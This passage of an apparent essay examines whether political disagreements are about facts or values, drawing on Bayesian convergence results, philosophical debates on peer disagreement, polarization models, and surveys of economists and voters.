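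"Not dogmatic" here means that neither person gives a probability of zero to something the other thinks possible, a condition mathematicians call absolute continuity. No amount of evidence can change odds of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that this condition is essentially necessary for opinions to merge.

The theorem's other conditions limit how well it applies to politics. It assumes that people see all the same evidence, but voters mostly see different parts of it. It also assumes an infinite sequence of evidence and sets no date by which two people's beliefs will be close, while parliament may vote next month. And the theorem shows convergence only in forecasts of further evidence, so people can agree on those forecasts and still disagree about what explains the evidence.

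The optimist and the pessimist can end up in this position. Suppose that each year one new study finding small losses may appear. The optimist thinks the chance of this is 80% if losses really are small and 20% if they are large. The pessimist, for the reasons he gave, puts the figures at 40% and 80%. Eight such studies appear over ten years. The optimist's odds that losses are small rise from 4:1 to 16,384:1, while the pessimist's fall from 1:4 to about 1:114. Both now put the chance of such a study at about 80% in any future year, even though they disagree almost completely about the size of the job losses.

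*Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) gives an example from astronomy. The stars look the same size all year round. People who put the earth at the centre of the universe expected this because they thought the stars stayed the same distance away. People who put the sun at the centre also expected it, because they thought the stars were so far away that the earth's movement made no visible difference.

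Joseph Doob proved a related theorem in 1949, under which a rational learner's beliefs converge on the truth. As Danenberg explains, this requires each possible truth to produce a different pattern of evidence. Danenberg also reports work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showing that even slight uncertainty about how probable the evidence is under each possible truth can leave people far apart, however much evidence they see. Disputes about means are somewhat easier to resolve because people can often look for another kind of evidence. Payroll tax records, for example, would show job losses whether or not a campaign group wanted to publish them.

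All this assumes people can keep track of every possibility. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, models a person who stores what he has learned in a limited number of memory states. When there are many possibilities compared with the available memory, the best plan can be to ignore some of them and concentrate on the rest. Two people who ignore different possibilities may then disagree forever, even after seeing the same endless public evidence. For instance, two confident colleagues may each ignore the possibility that they themselves are bad at the job, and each blame the other for poor results. Leung also shows that two people with the same prior can come to disagree just because one has more memory.

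### Rawls's burdens of judgment

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave more everyday reasons why people who reason well still disagree, and called them the burdens of judgment. In the summary given by Carlson (2020), in *Political Justificationism*, most of them concern facts:

- The evidence is dispersed. One person knows how restaurants in a city responded to a wage rise, and another knows about farms.
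- Much of it is hard to get at. Firms seldom publish the jobs they decided not to create.
- It is often indeterminate, so that even all of it together does not settle the question.
- It is complex and open to more than one reasonable interpretation, like the study that the optimist believed and the pessimist did not.

The remaining burden of judgment is that people can weigh competing goals differently given the same evidence. For example, they may disagree about how much the dollars that displaced workers lose should count. Rawls therefore expected people who use their reason freely to reach different conclusions on complex political matters, even if nobody had made a gross error.

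Carlson points out that more research can help with factual disputes in a way it can't with disputes about values. He warns that the process is seldom tidy, since the record may be muddled and people make excuses for results they dislike. Some of the factual burdens are also easier to remove than others. Dispersed evidence divides two people only until they pool it, and money can buy some of the evidence that is hard to get. But however much people share, the evidence can remain indeterminate and their interpretations can still conflict. Rawls's list therefore explains why two ministers disagree when they sit down to talk, but it doesn't settle whether both can rationally keep disagreeing after they have told each other everything.

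### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

Philosophers who say that the optimist and the pessimist cannot both be rational usually accept the uniqueness thesis. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defines it as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one level of confidence is rational. In Bayesian terms, there is a single rational prior, and even a slight departure from it is less than perfectly rational. If the optimist and the pessimist have the same evidence, the thesis implies that at least one of them was irrational before the new study appeared. Permissivists reject the thesis and can say that 80% and 20% were both reasonable.

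Kelly thinks uniqueness is false. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 while the other is slightly less confident. Each regards the other's figure as perfectly reasonable, and it is hard to see what either has done wrong. He adds that even Bayesians who want strict limits on rational priors mostly reject the idea of a single correct prior. But the example is more persuasive for small differences than for large ones. Someone who believes in uniqueness can also reply, as Christensen (2007) suggests in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, that evidence sometimes uniquely supports a range of probabilities rather than an exact number.

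Christensen's argument against permissivism begins with two doctors who examined the same patient and read the same literature. Only two theories could explain the symptoms: theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor gives more weight to simplicity, so he puts the probability of A at 65% and B at 35%. His colleague reverses the figures. If A is true, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to say that the evidence supports his colleague's figures as well as his own, and then order the painful treatment because his own are the ones he happens to hold.

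The doctor should also ask whether his colleague's way of weighing simplicity against fit generally leads to beliefs as accurate as those his own way produces. If it does, he has no reason to expect his own belief to be more accurate this time. If it does not, Christensen asks why he should call it equally rational. A permissivist might answer that a doctor has to act on some probability and can rationally act on his own. But this does not explain why he should keep a probability of 65% when he thinks 35% is just as good.

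I think Christensen's question is hard to avoid when people can check how accurate different ways of judging have been, but less pressing when they can't. Few governments have raised a minimum wage by half, for example, so an economist who trusts theory and one who trusts studies of smaller rises cannot compare their records on such cases. Carlson reports a similar argument from Alvin Goldman, who expects the rules of inquiry in politics to be permissive because the subject is so complex that a single rational answer to each question seems implausible. But the positions Goldman considers reasonable cluster around the best one, so they would not include both 80% and 20%.

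### Meeting an equal who disagrees

Even if two people both started with reasonable views, they might have to change their minds when they discover that they disagree. Philosophers have mostly asked whether this is true of peers, meaning people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

Christensen's best-known case is a restaurant bill. Two friends add the same tip and divide by five in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should clearly become less confident in his own figure, and should probably treat the two figures as about equally likely. He says the same of two forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

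*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a general rule called the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right in such a disagreement. If you thought then that you were both equally likely to be right, you should still think so. The optimist and the pessimist, as peers at 80% and 20%, should therefore both move to 50%, and both would then vote for the wage rise by a margin of one percentage point.

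Elga's main argument is against favouring your own judgment when you disagree with someone. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and conclude that you are the better judge, even though nobody has told you who won any of the races. Elga calls this conclusion absurd because you would have reached it merely by noticing disagreements and assuming that your friend made most of the mistakes.

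The rule lets you dismiss a silly answer. If your friend says that your share of a modest dinner is 280 dollars, you can remain confident in your answer of 28, because even before doing the sum you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer seemed insane to you. Elga adds that this changes if your friend finds your answer just as insane and each of you has been wrong about half the time in such cases.

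Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the evidence two people started with irrelevant once they meet. He uses the same figures, 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose that the evidence in fact makes the hypothesis unlikely, and that the person at 0.2 saw this while the person at 0.8 badly overestimated the evidence. Before they met, only the person at 0.8 had a reason to change, but the equal weight view now requires both to move equally far, to 0.5. Kelly accepts that the person who was right should probably move a little, but finds it implausible that both should move by the same amount.

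He also thinks the rule makes rational belief too easy. Suppose two people have evidence that supports a probability of only 0.3, but one estimates it at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. On the equal weight view, that is now the rational thing for both to believe, even though they have only averaged two misreadings of the evidence.

Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. He had given disagreement less weight in an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*. There he admitted to being unsettled that many people he respected rejected his thesis, but denied that this was a reason to doubt it. On the later view, people can't simply hold firm. In one of his cases, a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, and every colleague who examines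 it independently declares it unsound. Kelly says it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain, despite having correctly recognised that the proof was valid.

I think Kelly is right that two people cannot make a belief rational by averaging their mistakes. But his view does little to help the optimist and the pessimist work out who should revise their belief. The person who misread the evidence thinks he read it correctly, so advice to hold firm if you read it correctly will lead both to hold firm. They could find out who misread it only by going back over the evidence together, and they may already have done so.

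Elga and Kelly agree that two peers cannot both rationally stay at 80% and 20% if their evidence allows only one rational response. Elga requires both to move to the middle, while Kelly requires at least the one who was wrong to move a long way. Kelly does think that both could hold firm if the evidence allowed more than one reasonable answer. Otherwise, both can stay put only if each has a reason not to regard the other as a peer.

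### When neither side counts the other as an equal

Elga describes two friends, equally clever and honest, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. To decide whether the other is a peer on that question, each has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion. But they have discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and each thinks the other was mostly wrong. So even after setting abortion aside, each expects the other to get it wrong, and the equal weight view does not require either of them to move. Elga thinks this is the normal situation in politics.

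Elga contrasts political disagreement with disagreement about a multiplication problem. You can judge whether a friend is good at multiplying without having a view about the answer. Political questions are tangled together, so you have no neutral way to judge the other person, and the people you count as peers will tend to be those who already agree with you. Elga notes that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident.

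According to Carlson, Martin Ebeling holds that the duty to move towards a peer's view weakens as a dispute turns out to cover more questions. Klemens Kappel similarly holds, Carlson reports, that a very deep disagreement is weaker evidence that you have made a mistake than a shallower one. *Disagreement* (2012) argues that people rarely disagree with someone they acknowledge as a peer.

People on both sides can use Elga's reasoning equally well to dismiss each other, which should worry anyone who relies on it. Suppose the optimist has been right about unions, tariffs and price controls, and the pessimist has been wrong about all three. The pessimist believes the reverse, so he has the same grounds for dismissing the optimist as the optimist has for dismissing him. If both are rational, it is only in the sense that each reasons correctly from what he already believes.

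Disputes about means are easier to check than the dispute in Elga's abortion case, because nobody can look up whether human beings have souls, but statisticians do count jobs after governments raise wages. The optimist and the pessimist could each forecast the effects of a dozen wage rises whose results neither has seen, and compare their accuracy, as Christensen's forecasters could. If one did much worse, he would have a reason to defer to the other that does not depend on who is right about unions. People have less excuse for treating each other as unreliable when related questions are mostly factual and the answers have been recorded.

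### Splitting apart with the same interests

Judging people's reliability by their opinions can also divide a group that starts without camps. The dispute over chronic Lyme disease led O'Connor and Weatherall to study this in *Scientific Polarization* (2017). Lyme disease is a tick-borne infection that doctors usually treat with a short course of antibiotics. Some physicians believe that it can persist afterwards and that long courses help, and they point to infected macaques that still tested positive after intense treatment. Most physicians disagree, citing controlled trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both groups seem to want to reduce patients' suffering, and they have access to the same research. But one side regards the other as quacks, and the other side thinks its opponents are in the pay of industry.

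In their model, between 2 and 20 scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They all want the treatment that works more often, so they share an end. Each starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who are more than 50% confident try B on some patients and share all the results with everyone. The rest use A, which teaches them nothing new. If all the scientists trust one another's results completely, the group always reaches a consensus, usually that B is better but sometimes, after a run of bad luck, that A is.

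O'Connor and Weatherall then make trust depend on agreement. The further apart two scientists are, the less likely each thinks it that the other's reported results are accurate. They update by a rule of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new confidence = t × (confidence if the report is true) + (1 − t) × (confidence if it is false)

How far a report changes someone's mind can depend on how much she trusts it. In one example, a scientist who is 60% confident that treatment B is better than treatment A tries B on ten patients and succeeds with seven, which raises her confidence to 88%. A colleague at 30% would move to about 68% if she trusted the report completely, and would start using B. But if scientists ignore anyone who is at least 50 points away from them, and trust falls steadily up to that distance, the colleague's trust in the report is about 0.46. She would be at 26% if she thought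 the report was false, so she moves only to 0.46 × 68% + 0.54 × 26%, or about 45%, and goes on using A. The two scientists are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so she will trust the next report even less.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the groups split permanently, with some scientists becoming more than 99% confident in B while the others stayed below 50% and ignored them. Another 40% of the groups agreed on B, and 10% agreed on A. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the percentages depend on the settings. Other results held more generally. Stronger distrust led to more splits and more scientists with false beliefs. Distrust too weak to cause a permanent split still made consensus take two or three times as long. When scientists took a distrusted colleague's report as evidence for the opposite, even more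 of them ended up wrong.

Nobody in the model withholds data, lies or has a stake in one of the treatments. Everyone also hears from everyone else, so the splits do not come from people seeing only what their own side publishes. It is less clear that the scientists are rational. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that their rule is reasonable, since most scientists are right not to trust known quacks.

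One difficulty with the rule is that the order of the evidence matters. Suppose a doctor at 52% has two colleagues at 99%, and each has sent her a report of a bad run with B. She is 47 points from both, so she will pay some attention to whichever report she reads first. If it takes her below 49%, she will ignore the other one. Her final opinion therefore depends on which report she read first, although a rational person should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order.

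The scientists also treat a colleague as unreliable merely for disagreeing about the question at issue, which Elga's argument about the horse races rules out. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor extended the model so that trust depends on agreement about several questions, and found that groups break into factions that disagree about all of them. This is closer to what Elga allows, since the scientists now use a colleague's views on other questions to judge her reliability.

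*Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a later model without distrust, in which every scientist sees every result and accepts it as accurate. The scientists all start 50% confident in a hypothesis that is true, but they differ about how strongly a given result supports it, much as the optimist and the pessimist did. They discuss this only with colleagues whose confidence in the hypothesis is close to their own. Groups sometimes reached a consensus and sometimes split, and the more data the scientists shared, the more often they split. This is probably because a large study moves people so far in different directions that they are no longer close enough to discuss what it means.

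O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group, such as independent researchers convened by a science foundation, to survey the evidence on Lyme disease, because each camp might trust people whose views are closer to its own than its opponents' are. Such a survey could help where the camps doubt each other's data. In Michelini and colleagues' model, nobody doubts the data, so a neutral survey would help only if it also led people to agree on what the results show.

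## How much real policy disagreement is about means

To test Friedman's claim that most policy disputes are about means, researchers have to ask the same people which policies they favour, what they expect those policies to do, and what they care about. If he was right, differences in what people predict should account for most of their differences over policy. Economists are a good group to start with, because they know the evidence better than most citizens do and Friedman expected progress in economics to narrow such differences.

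### What divided economists in 1996

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, report two surveys from the summer of 1996 of specialists in labour economics and in public economics (the study of taxes and government spending) at the universities with the 40 leading American economics departments. Sixty-five labour economists (39% of those contacted) and 69 public economists (66%) responded.

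The economists marked their opinion of each of six or seven policy proposals on a line from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. They also gave best estimates of the economic quantities that bear on those proposals, such as how much more people work when their wages rise. They marked four more lines to show their values. Two were about whether the federal government should do more or less to redistribute income, the second supposing it could do so without distorting anyone's behaviour. The other two were about whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency, and to individual or to social responsibility. Finally, the economists said which party they identified with.

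The economists disagreed about almost every proposal. Only one of the 13, a 25-cent-a-gallon increase in the gasoline tax, had at least three quarters of them on the same side. On a typical proposal, their marks were spread about as widely as if they had placed them on the line at random.

Values predicted these opinions much better than estimates did. The median correlation between an answer about values and a policy opinion was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For estimates that economic theory links to the policy opinion, the medians were 0.19 and 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other, which for labour economists is about 28% for values and under 4% for estimates.

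Fuchs and colleagues then measured the separate effects of values, estimates and party, holding the other two fixed each time. Values had a statistically significant effect on all six labour proposals and on five of the seven in public economics. Estimates had a statistically significant effect on only one labour proposal, abolishing a federal affirmative action programme. Economists who attributed more of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination were more opposed to abolishing it. In public economics, estimates mattered for proposals to increase tax breaks for retirement saving and to shift school funding from local to state government. Party added little once values were taken into account.

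One labour proposal was to raise the federal minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.15 dollars an hour. The researchers also asked how much a 10% rise in the minimum wage would change teenage employment. The median answer was a fall of 1%, and the middle half of the answers spanned three percentage points. These estimates explained about 1% of the variation in opinions on the proposal, while the answers about values explained 53%. Excluding one economist's extreme estimate made the link between estimates and opinions statistically significant, but the link disappeared when the calculation included values.

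The break-even point may explain part of this, depending on how many working teenagers the law affects. Someone who judges a 10% rise by workers' total earnings should support it unless more than 9.1% of them lose their jobs, so an economist who expects no losses and one who expects 3% should both support it. Fuchs and colleagues also suggest that labour economists may care more about who gains and who loses than about the number of jobs. But the estimates are for all teenage employment, which includes many teenagers who already earn more than the new minimum. Suppose the law affects only a quarter of working teenagers, and all the losses fall on them. Then a 1% fall in teenage employment means that 4% of the affected teenagers lose their jobs, and a 3% fall means that 12% do. On that assumption, the economists' estimates lay on both sides of 9.1% and should have predicted their opinions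 much better than they did.

Labour economists largely agreed that trade unions raise their members' pay by 10 to 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to H. Gregg Lewis, who spent years reconciling the conflicting studies. The economists still split over a proposal to let workers form a union by signing cards, and their values predicted which side they took. This does not cleanly test Friedman's claim, because higher pay for union members can count for a policy (it redistributes income) or against it (it distorts hiring). The economists also disagreed about whether unions make firms more productive, but their views on this predicted their opinions of the proposal only when the researchers left values and political party out of the analysis.

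The survey also suggests that these economists' estimates had not converged partly because the economists were too confident in them. Each gave a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true figure. On the typical question, 41% of the labour economists' ranges and 34% of the public economists' ranges left out the average of all the estimates. If that average was close to the truth, only a little over 5% should have done so. Economists with unusual estimates did tend to give wider ranges, but rarely wide enough to include their colleagues' estimates.

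Fuchs had got a similar result from 50 leading health economists. They mostly agreed about what determines people's health and what determines spending on it, but they disagreed considerably about health policy. Their few factual disagreements seemed to play no role in their disagreement about policy.

### Whether the questions measured ends

This evidence counts against Friedman only if the values questions measured ends, and Fuchs and colleagues doubt that the questions did so cleanly. The questions asked what the government should do compared with what it does now, so the answers depend on what people think the government already does and what they expect more of it to achieve. The researchers acknowledge that one could call the answers "non-specific" policy preferences. For example, someone who wants more redistribution because he expects it to reduce crime or keep families together is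 stating a belief about means.

The survey asked economists about redistribution twice, once plainly and once on the assumption that it would not distort anyone's behaviour. Under that assumption, average support rose by 12 points out of 100 in labour economics and 16 in public economics. Their answers to the plain question therefore depended partly on how much distortion they expected, as well as on how much it mattered to them.

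This makes the strong correlations less surprising. Someone who favours more redistribution will usually favour higher welfare payments, whatever the reason. The comparison also put estimates at a disadvantage, because economists gave both their values and their policy opinions by marking a line, whereas each estimate was a single number that covered only a small part of what they believed about a policy. The 1996 survey is good evidence that the quantities economists argue about in journals did not explain why they wanted different policies, but weaker evidence that their ends did. Fuchs and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for the factual questions behind economists' values, and noted that they had not asked what evidence would change anyone's mind.

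### Economists in 2020

Later surveys cover many more economists but do not separate values from predictions. For *Consensus among economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) asked members of the American Economic Association whether they agreed, agreed with provisos, or disagreed with 46 propositions. They analysed about 1,400 replies and compared them with answers from earlier surveys. The table shows the answers to two propositions over time, leaving out economists who agreed with provisos.

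| Survey | Minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers: agree / disagree | Income distribution in the US should be more equal: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63% / 18% | 41% / 32% |
| 2000 | 46% / 27% | 40% / 32% |
| 2011 | 40% / 26% | 51% / 23% |
| 2020–21 | 30% / 35% | 65% / 14% |

In 1990 most economists agreed that a minimum wage raises unemployment but were divided over whether incomes should be more equal. Thirty years later most agreed that incomes should be more equal but were split almost evenly three ways over the minimum wage's effect on unemployment. If the equality proposition expresses an end, their disputes over wage policy may have moved closer to the disagreement about means that Friedman described. The propositions are crude, though. Two economists who both want incomes to be "more equal" may want very different amounts of equality, and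 "raises unemployment" covers a 1% loss of jobs as well as a 15% loss.

These economists may also have valued equality partly as a means. In 2000, 53% of them rejected the claim that the distribution of income and wealth has little effect on stability and growth, and in 2020–21, 78% did. Some may have come to want more equal incomes because they came to think that inequality damages the economy. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suggest that new research lies behind the largest shifts in opinion, though they have not yet tested this. Different people also answered in different years, so the figures don't establish whether anyone changed their mind.

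Economists look even more united on two expert panels, one in the United States and one in Europe, each with about 50 members who answer a question every week. According to a University of Bristol blog, only about 8% of members oppose the majority on a typical question. The other 92% don't necessarily agree, since members can also say they are uncertain.

### Do citizens want the same things?

Friedman was writing about citizens, most of whom have no view on how wages affect labour supply. A more direct argument for his claim about them is that, on the issues Americans rank as most important, most of them agree about what they want and disagree about which policy would bring it about. Nearly everyone wants a growing economy and safe streets. Each side finds its own facts so obvious that it doesn't realise the other side disputes them, so it concludes that its opponents must want something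 else.

Partisans sometimes talk as if their opponents had hostile aims. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* quotes Republicans who complain of an "attack on traditional family values and the free market" and Democrats who complain of a "war on the poor". Recent reporting suggests that both sides exaggerate the gap. Langfitt (2026), in *Is America really that polarized?*, describes research finding that a majority of Americans form a "messy middle" with overlapping political views. In PBS News' *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'* (2026), researchers found agreement on more than 100 policies and think that politics divides Americans more than policy does.

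Such findings are encouraging, but they do not test Friedman's claim, because he was talking about people's disputes and the findings cover only what people agree on. An issue on which people share both ends and beliefs is unlikely to stay contested for long, so the issues that remain in politics are not a fair sample. People can also support the same policy for different reasons. One voter may like a tax on gasoline because it cuts pollution and another because it pays for roads.

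A more serious weakness in the case for shared ends is that voters can accept the same values and still rank them very differently, as Jacoby found. Asking about one end at a time will therefore reveal a great deal of agreement but may miss much of what people are arguing about.

*Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2023) reports an experiment that tried to compare the two kinds of difference directly. It asked people how they thought things were, and how they would ideally like them to be, on income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending. Democrats and Republicans were at least as far apart about the present as about their ideals, which is what Friedman would expect. But correcting people's beliefs about the present brought the parties closer on some ideals and no closer on policy. Friedman predicted that correcting the facts would leave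 people's aims unchanged and bring their policy views together.

People may keep their policy views after a correction because those views did not depend on the corrected fact, or because they held the policy view first and picked up the fact afterwards. Corrections can also change people's ideals. If someone's ideal level of defence spending changes when she learns the current level, she probably did not value her original ideal for its own sake. She may have wanted a bit more than current spending, so her answer depended on what she thought current spending was.

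Surveys of ends and beliefs also depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. *Expressive Survey Responding*, by Malka and Adelman, re-examines influential research suggesting that many partisans report false beliefs that suit their party, without really holding them, because it feels good. If that is common, surveys overstate how much people disagree about facts. Reported values may be no more reliable. A political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How political values and social influence drive polarization* found that people take their stated values from those around them, so Democrats say they value equality, and Republicans moral traditionalism, because members of their party are supposed to.

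Even the amount of disagreement depends on what people are thinking about. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of some of their 12,960 American subjects to either an economic or a cultural conflict. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35%, and some people switched between the conservative and progressive sides. The subjects received no new information, so new evidence about means cannot explain the change. A survey taken during a campaign about immigration may therefore find a different mix of disagreements from one taken six months later.

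### Asking people to suppose different facts

Conditional questions avoid some of these problems by asking people directly whether a fact would matter to them. In one such survey, researchers asked people for their view on a policy, then asked them to suppose that the policy would have bad consequences. About a third of all respondents shifted their view. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that beliefs about consequences may affect policy preferences at least as much as values do.

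A third is a substantial share, but most disputes would remain. If a third of a policy's supporters would change sides if it turned out badly, and a third of its opponents would change sides if it turned out well, any single finding would reconcile only a third of the possible pairs of supporter and opponent. If readiness to change on one side is unrelated to readiness on the other, both people would be open to changing in one pair out of nine, so evidence would reconcile them whichever way it pointed. In four pairs out of nine, only one person would be open to changing, so evidence would help only if it went against that person's view. In the remaining four, neither would change.

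These figures could be too low, since the questions mentioned particular consequences and other consequences might have changed some people's minds. They could also be too high, since some people probably softened their view without changing sides, and it is easy to concede a point to a stranger in a survey. Other survey research has found that people whose original attitudes are weak, uninformed or conflicted switch most readily. Some of them may have had no settled view to begin with. In research on unpopular or controversial groups, people who began by tolerating a group were more likely to switch than people who began by opposing it. A conditional question put to only one side of a dispute can therefore give a misleading picture of the whole.

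People who weigh ends differently may both change their position on a policy if the supposed consequences are bad enough, so a change of position does not prove that they share an end.

The most puzzling result is that about a third of the people who felt most strongly at the start expressed their view even more strongly when asked to suppose that their preferred policy would have bad consequences. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a challenge can harden an opinion, which psychologists have found when they show people evidence against their views. The other is that these people were objecting to the question, because they do not think policy should depend on consequences at all. On the second explanation, they resemble the minister who would not publish a false forecast however many workers stood to gain, and no evidence about results would change their minds.

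The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking people to suppose consequences that favour their view might. Someone who accepts a moral constraint should give the same answer, because the consequences were never the reason for it. Someone who holds a view because he expects it to work should become firmer, but so should someone who merely dislikes being contradicted. The researchers would therefore have to ask about people's reasons as well.

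Cecilia Wainryb's studies in developmental psychology found that some moral judgements changed with people's factual assumptions. Results like hers support moral realists who say that much moral disagreement is about facts. They do not show that all moral differences would disappear if people agreed on the facts. The standard example of one that might remain is the "culture of honor". Doris and Plakias argue that white Southerners' greater acceptance of violence in response to an insult would persist despite such agreement.

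Whether the disagreement would survive agreement on the facts depends on why people accept the violence today. In a herding society, a man who let an insult pass might invite thieves to take his animals, so hitting back protected his living. A Southerner who still believes that an unanswered insult leads to worse trouble holds a factual belief, and he might change his mind about the violence if he learned it was false. But if he agreed that a man could walk away without harm and still thought less of him for doing so, he would be valuing honour for its own sake. Cohen and Nisbett's account of where the attitude came from does not settle which is true, because people can come to value a means as an end, as when someone takes a job for the money and comes to care about the work. The history could explain why Northerners and Southerners differ in their ends, but it does not prove that they do.

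### A study that asks about values and consequences together

In *Political Polarization*, a study plan registered in August 2025, Savannah Noray, Kadeem Noray and Stephen Zhu plan to ask the same people about values, policies and expected consequences. The plan calls for 500 people in a preliminary survey and 1,000 in the main one, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants say whether they agree with value statements connected to policies, such as that equality of opportunity matters. They also say which policies they support and predict how members of the other party answered the value statements.

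The researchers then tell a random half of the participants in the main survey what their opponents really value. Everyone next reports what good and bad effects they expect a policy to have, and whether they would switch sides if they knew for certain that a given effect would or would not happen. Finally, they predict how an opponent would answer these questions, and earn a bonus if they are right.

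This design improves on the earlier conditional survey by starting from the effects each person expects, then asking what they would think if those effects did occur and if they did not. It can also show whether people underestimate how willing their opponents are to change their minds.

The study is weaker on whether the two parties share ends. The researchers will measure this by the gap between the parties' average rates of agreement with each value statement. If 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with a statement, the gap is zero, but a Democrat and a Republican picked at random would still give different answers 48% of the time. Two people who both agree may also give equality of opportunity a different weight or mean different things by it. The answers about switching are a better guide to such differences, since a person who says no effect would change his mind probably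 has a reason for his view other than the policy's effects.

The random assignment serves a different purpose, which is to find out whether people feel more warmly towards their opponents when they learn what those opponents value. The researchers measure warmth in four ways:

- Participants choose whether a 50-dollar donation should go to a left-leaning, a right-leaning or a bipartisan organisation, and the researchers carry out one participant's choice at random.
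- They rate their warmth towards people in the other party from 0 to 100.
- They say whether they would like a newsletter from Braver Angels, an American organisation that tries to reduce political division.
- They say how much of a 500-dollar lottery prize they would give to Braver Angels if they won it.

Two of these involve real money, which makes polite answers less likely. There is some reason to expect an effect. *New research suggests highlighting shared values can bridge America's political divide* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that people saw the country as less polarised and felt more hopeful after Lukas Wolf and Paul Hanel showed them how far the values of Republicans and Democrats overlap. *Americans often fail to notice when Democrats and Republicans are moving in...* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which learning that both parties' opinions had moved the same way softened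 animosity, as long as people did not dwell on the remaining gaps. That condition could matter here, because a participant may learn that her opponents share a value and then remember that they oppose the policy she thinks it requires.

In June 2026 Noray and colleagues registered a follow-up with 2,000 participants, half of whom learn what their opponents think about the value they rank highest. This should be a better test of warmth, since people may not care whether an opponent shares a value that means little to them. The registration does not mention the questions about switching, so the follow-up may reveal less about the source of people's disagreements. The registry shows no results for either experiment, and the project is due to end on 31 December 2026.

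## When beliefs about means follow from values or party loyalty

A voter who opposes the wage rise and expects it to put 15% of the workers out of work may have formed those two opinions in either order. Perhaps she studied the evidence, arrived at 15% and concluded that the rise was a mistake. Or perhaps she dislikes governments setting wages, or has always voted for the party that opposes the rise, and settled on 15% because it suited her. She would give the optimist the same answer in both cases, and she may not know herself which is true. In the second case the 15% is a motivated belief, one shaped by what she wants or values and not only by evidence. Her disagreement with the optimist then looks like one about means, but evidence about jobs would not end it, because she did not oppose the rise out of concern for jobs.

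### Wrong in itself and useless as well

Someone who accepts a moral rule can admit that breaking it would do more good than harm and still refuse to break it. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that people tend to avoid this uncomfortable position. The more immoral participants thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. This held for invented dilemmas and for real disputes such as the one over capital punishment.

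A correlation like this could also arise if people who learn that executions deter nobody come to find them more immoral. Liu and Ditto therefore also gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays did not discuss its effects, yet readers changed their beliefs about its drawbacks and benefits.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, argue that this habit makes political conflict worse, because groups that start with different values end up with different factual beliefs as well. The habit can also hide a moral constraint. The minister who refused to publish a false forecast was certain that nobody would find out. Few real ministers would be so certain, and one who hated lying would probably come to think that a journalist would uncover the lie. She and her colleague would then argue about the chances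 of discovery, although their real disagreement is about whether a government may lie to its citizens. Förster's rule that only good comes from good is the same habit stated as a general law.

### Reminding people which side they are on

In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether merely thinking about their values changes people's factual beliefs. In January 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans. They wrote one statement about values and one about facts for each of six policy areas.

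| Topic | Value | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | People should be free to move between countries | Free movement of labour benefits all countries economically |
| Animal welfare | Eating animals is wrong | Animals feel less pain than humans |
| Gender equality | Policy should aim at gender equality | Discrimination is the main reason why women earn less |
| Abortion | Abortion should be legal | Abortion causes more psychological distress than miscarriage |
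| Prostitution | Prostitution should be illegal | Liberal prostitution laws make human trafficking easier |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples should have the same rights as other couples | Societies that allow same-sex marriage are happier |

One group of 375 people rated how likely they thought each factual statement was, on a five-point scale. Another group of 385 did the same after saying how far they agreed with the value statements. Barron and colleagues scored the factual answers so that a high number meant a belief that supports the left's position. Among people who gave only their beliefs, those on the left averaged about 3.59 and those on the right about 3.33. Among people who had thought about their values first, the averages were 3.67 and 3.20. The gap grew from 0.27 to 0.47, an increase of about three quarters, though nobody had learned anything new. Overall, the two groups still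 gave almost the same answers, because the two sides had moved in opposite directions.

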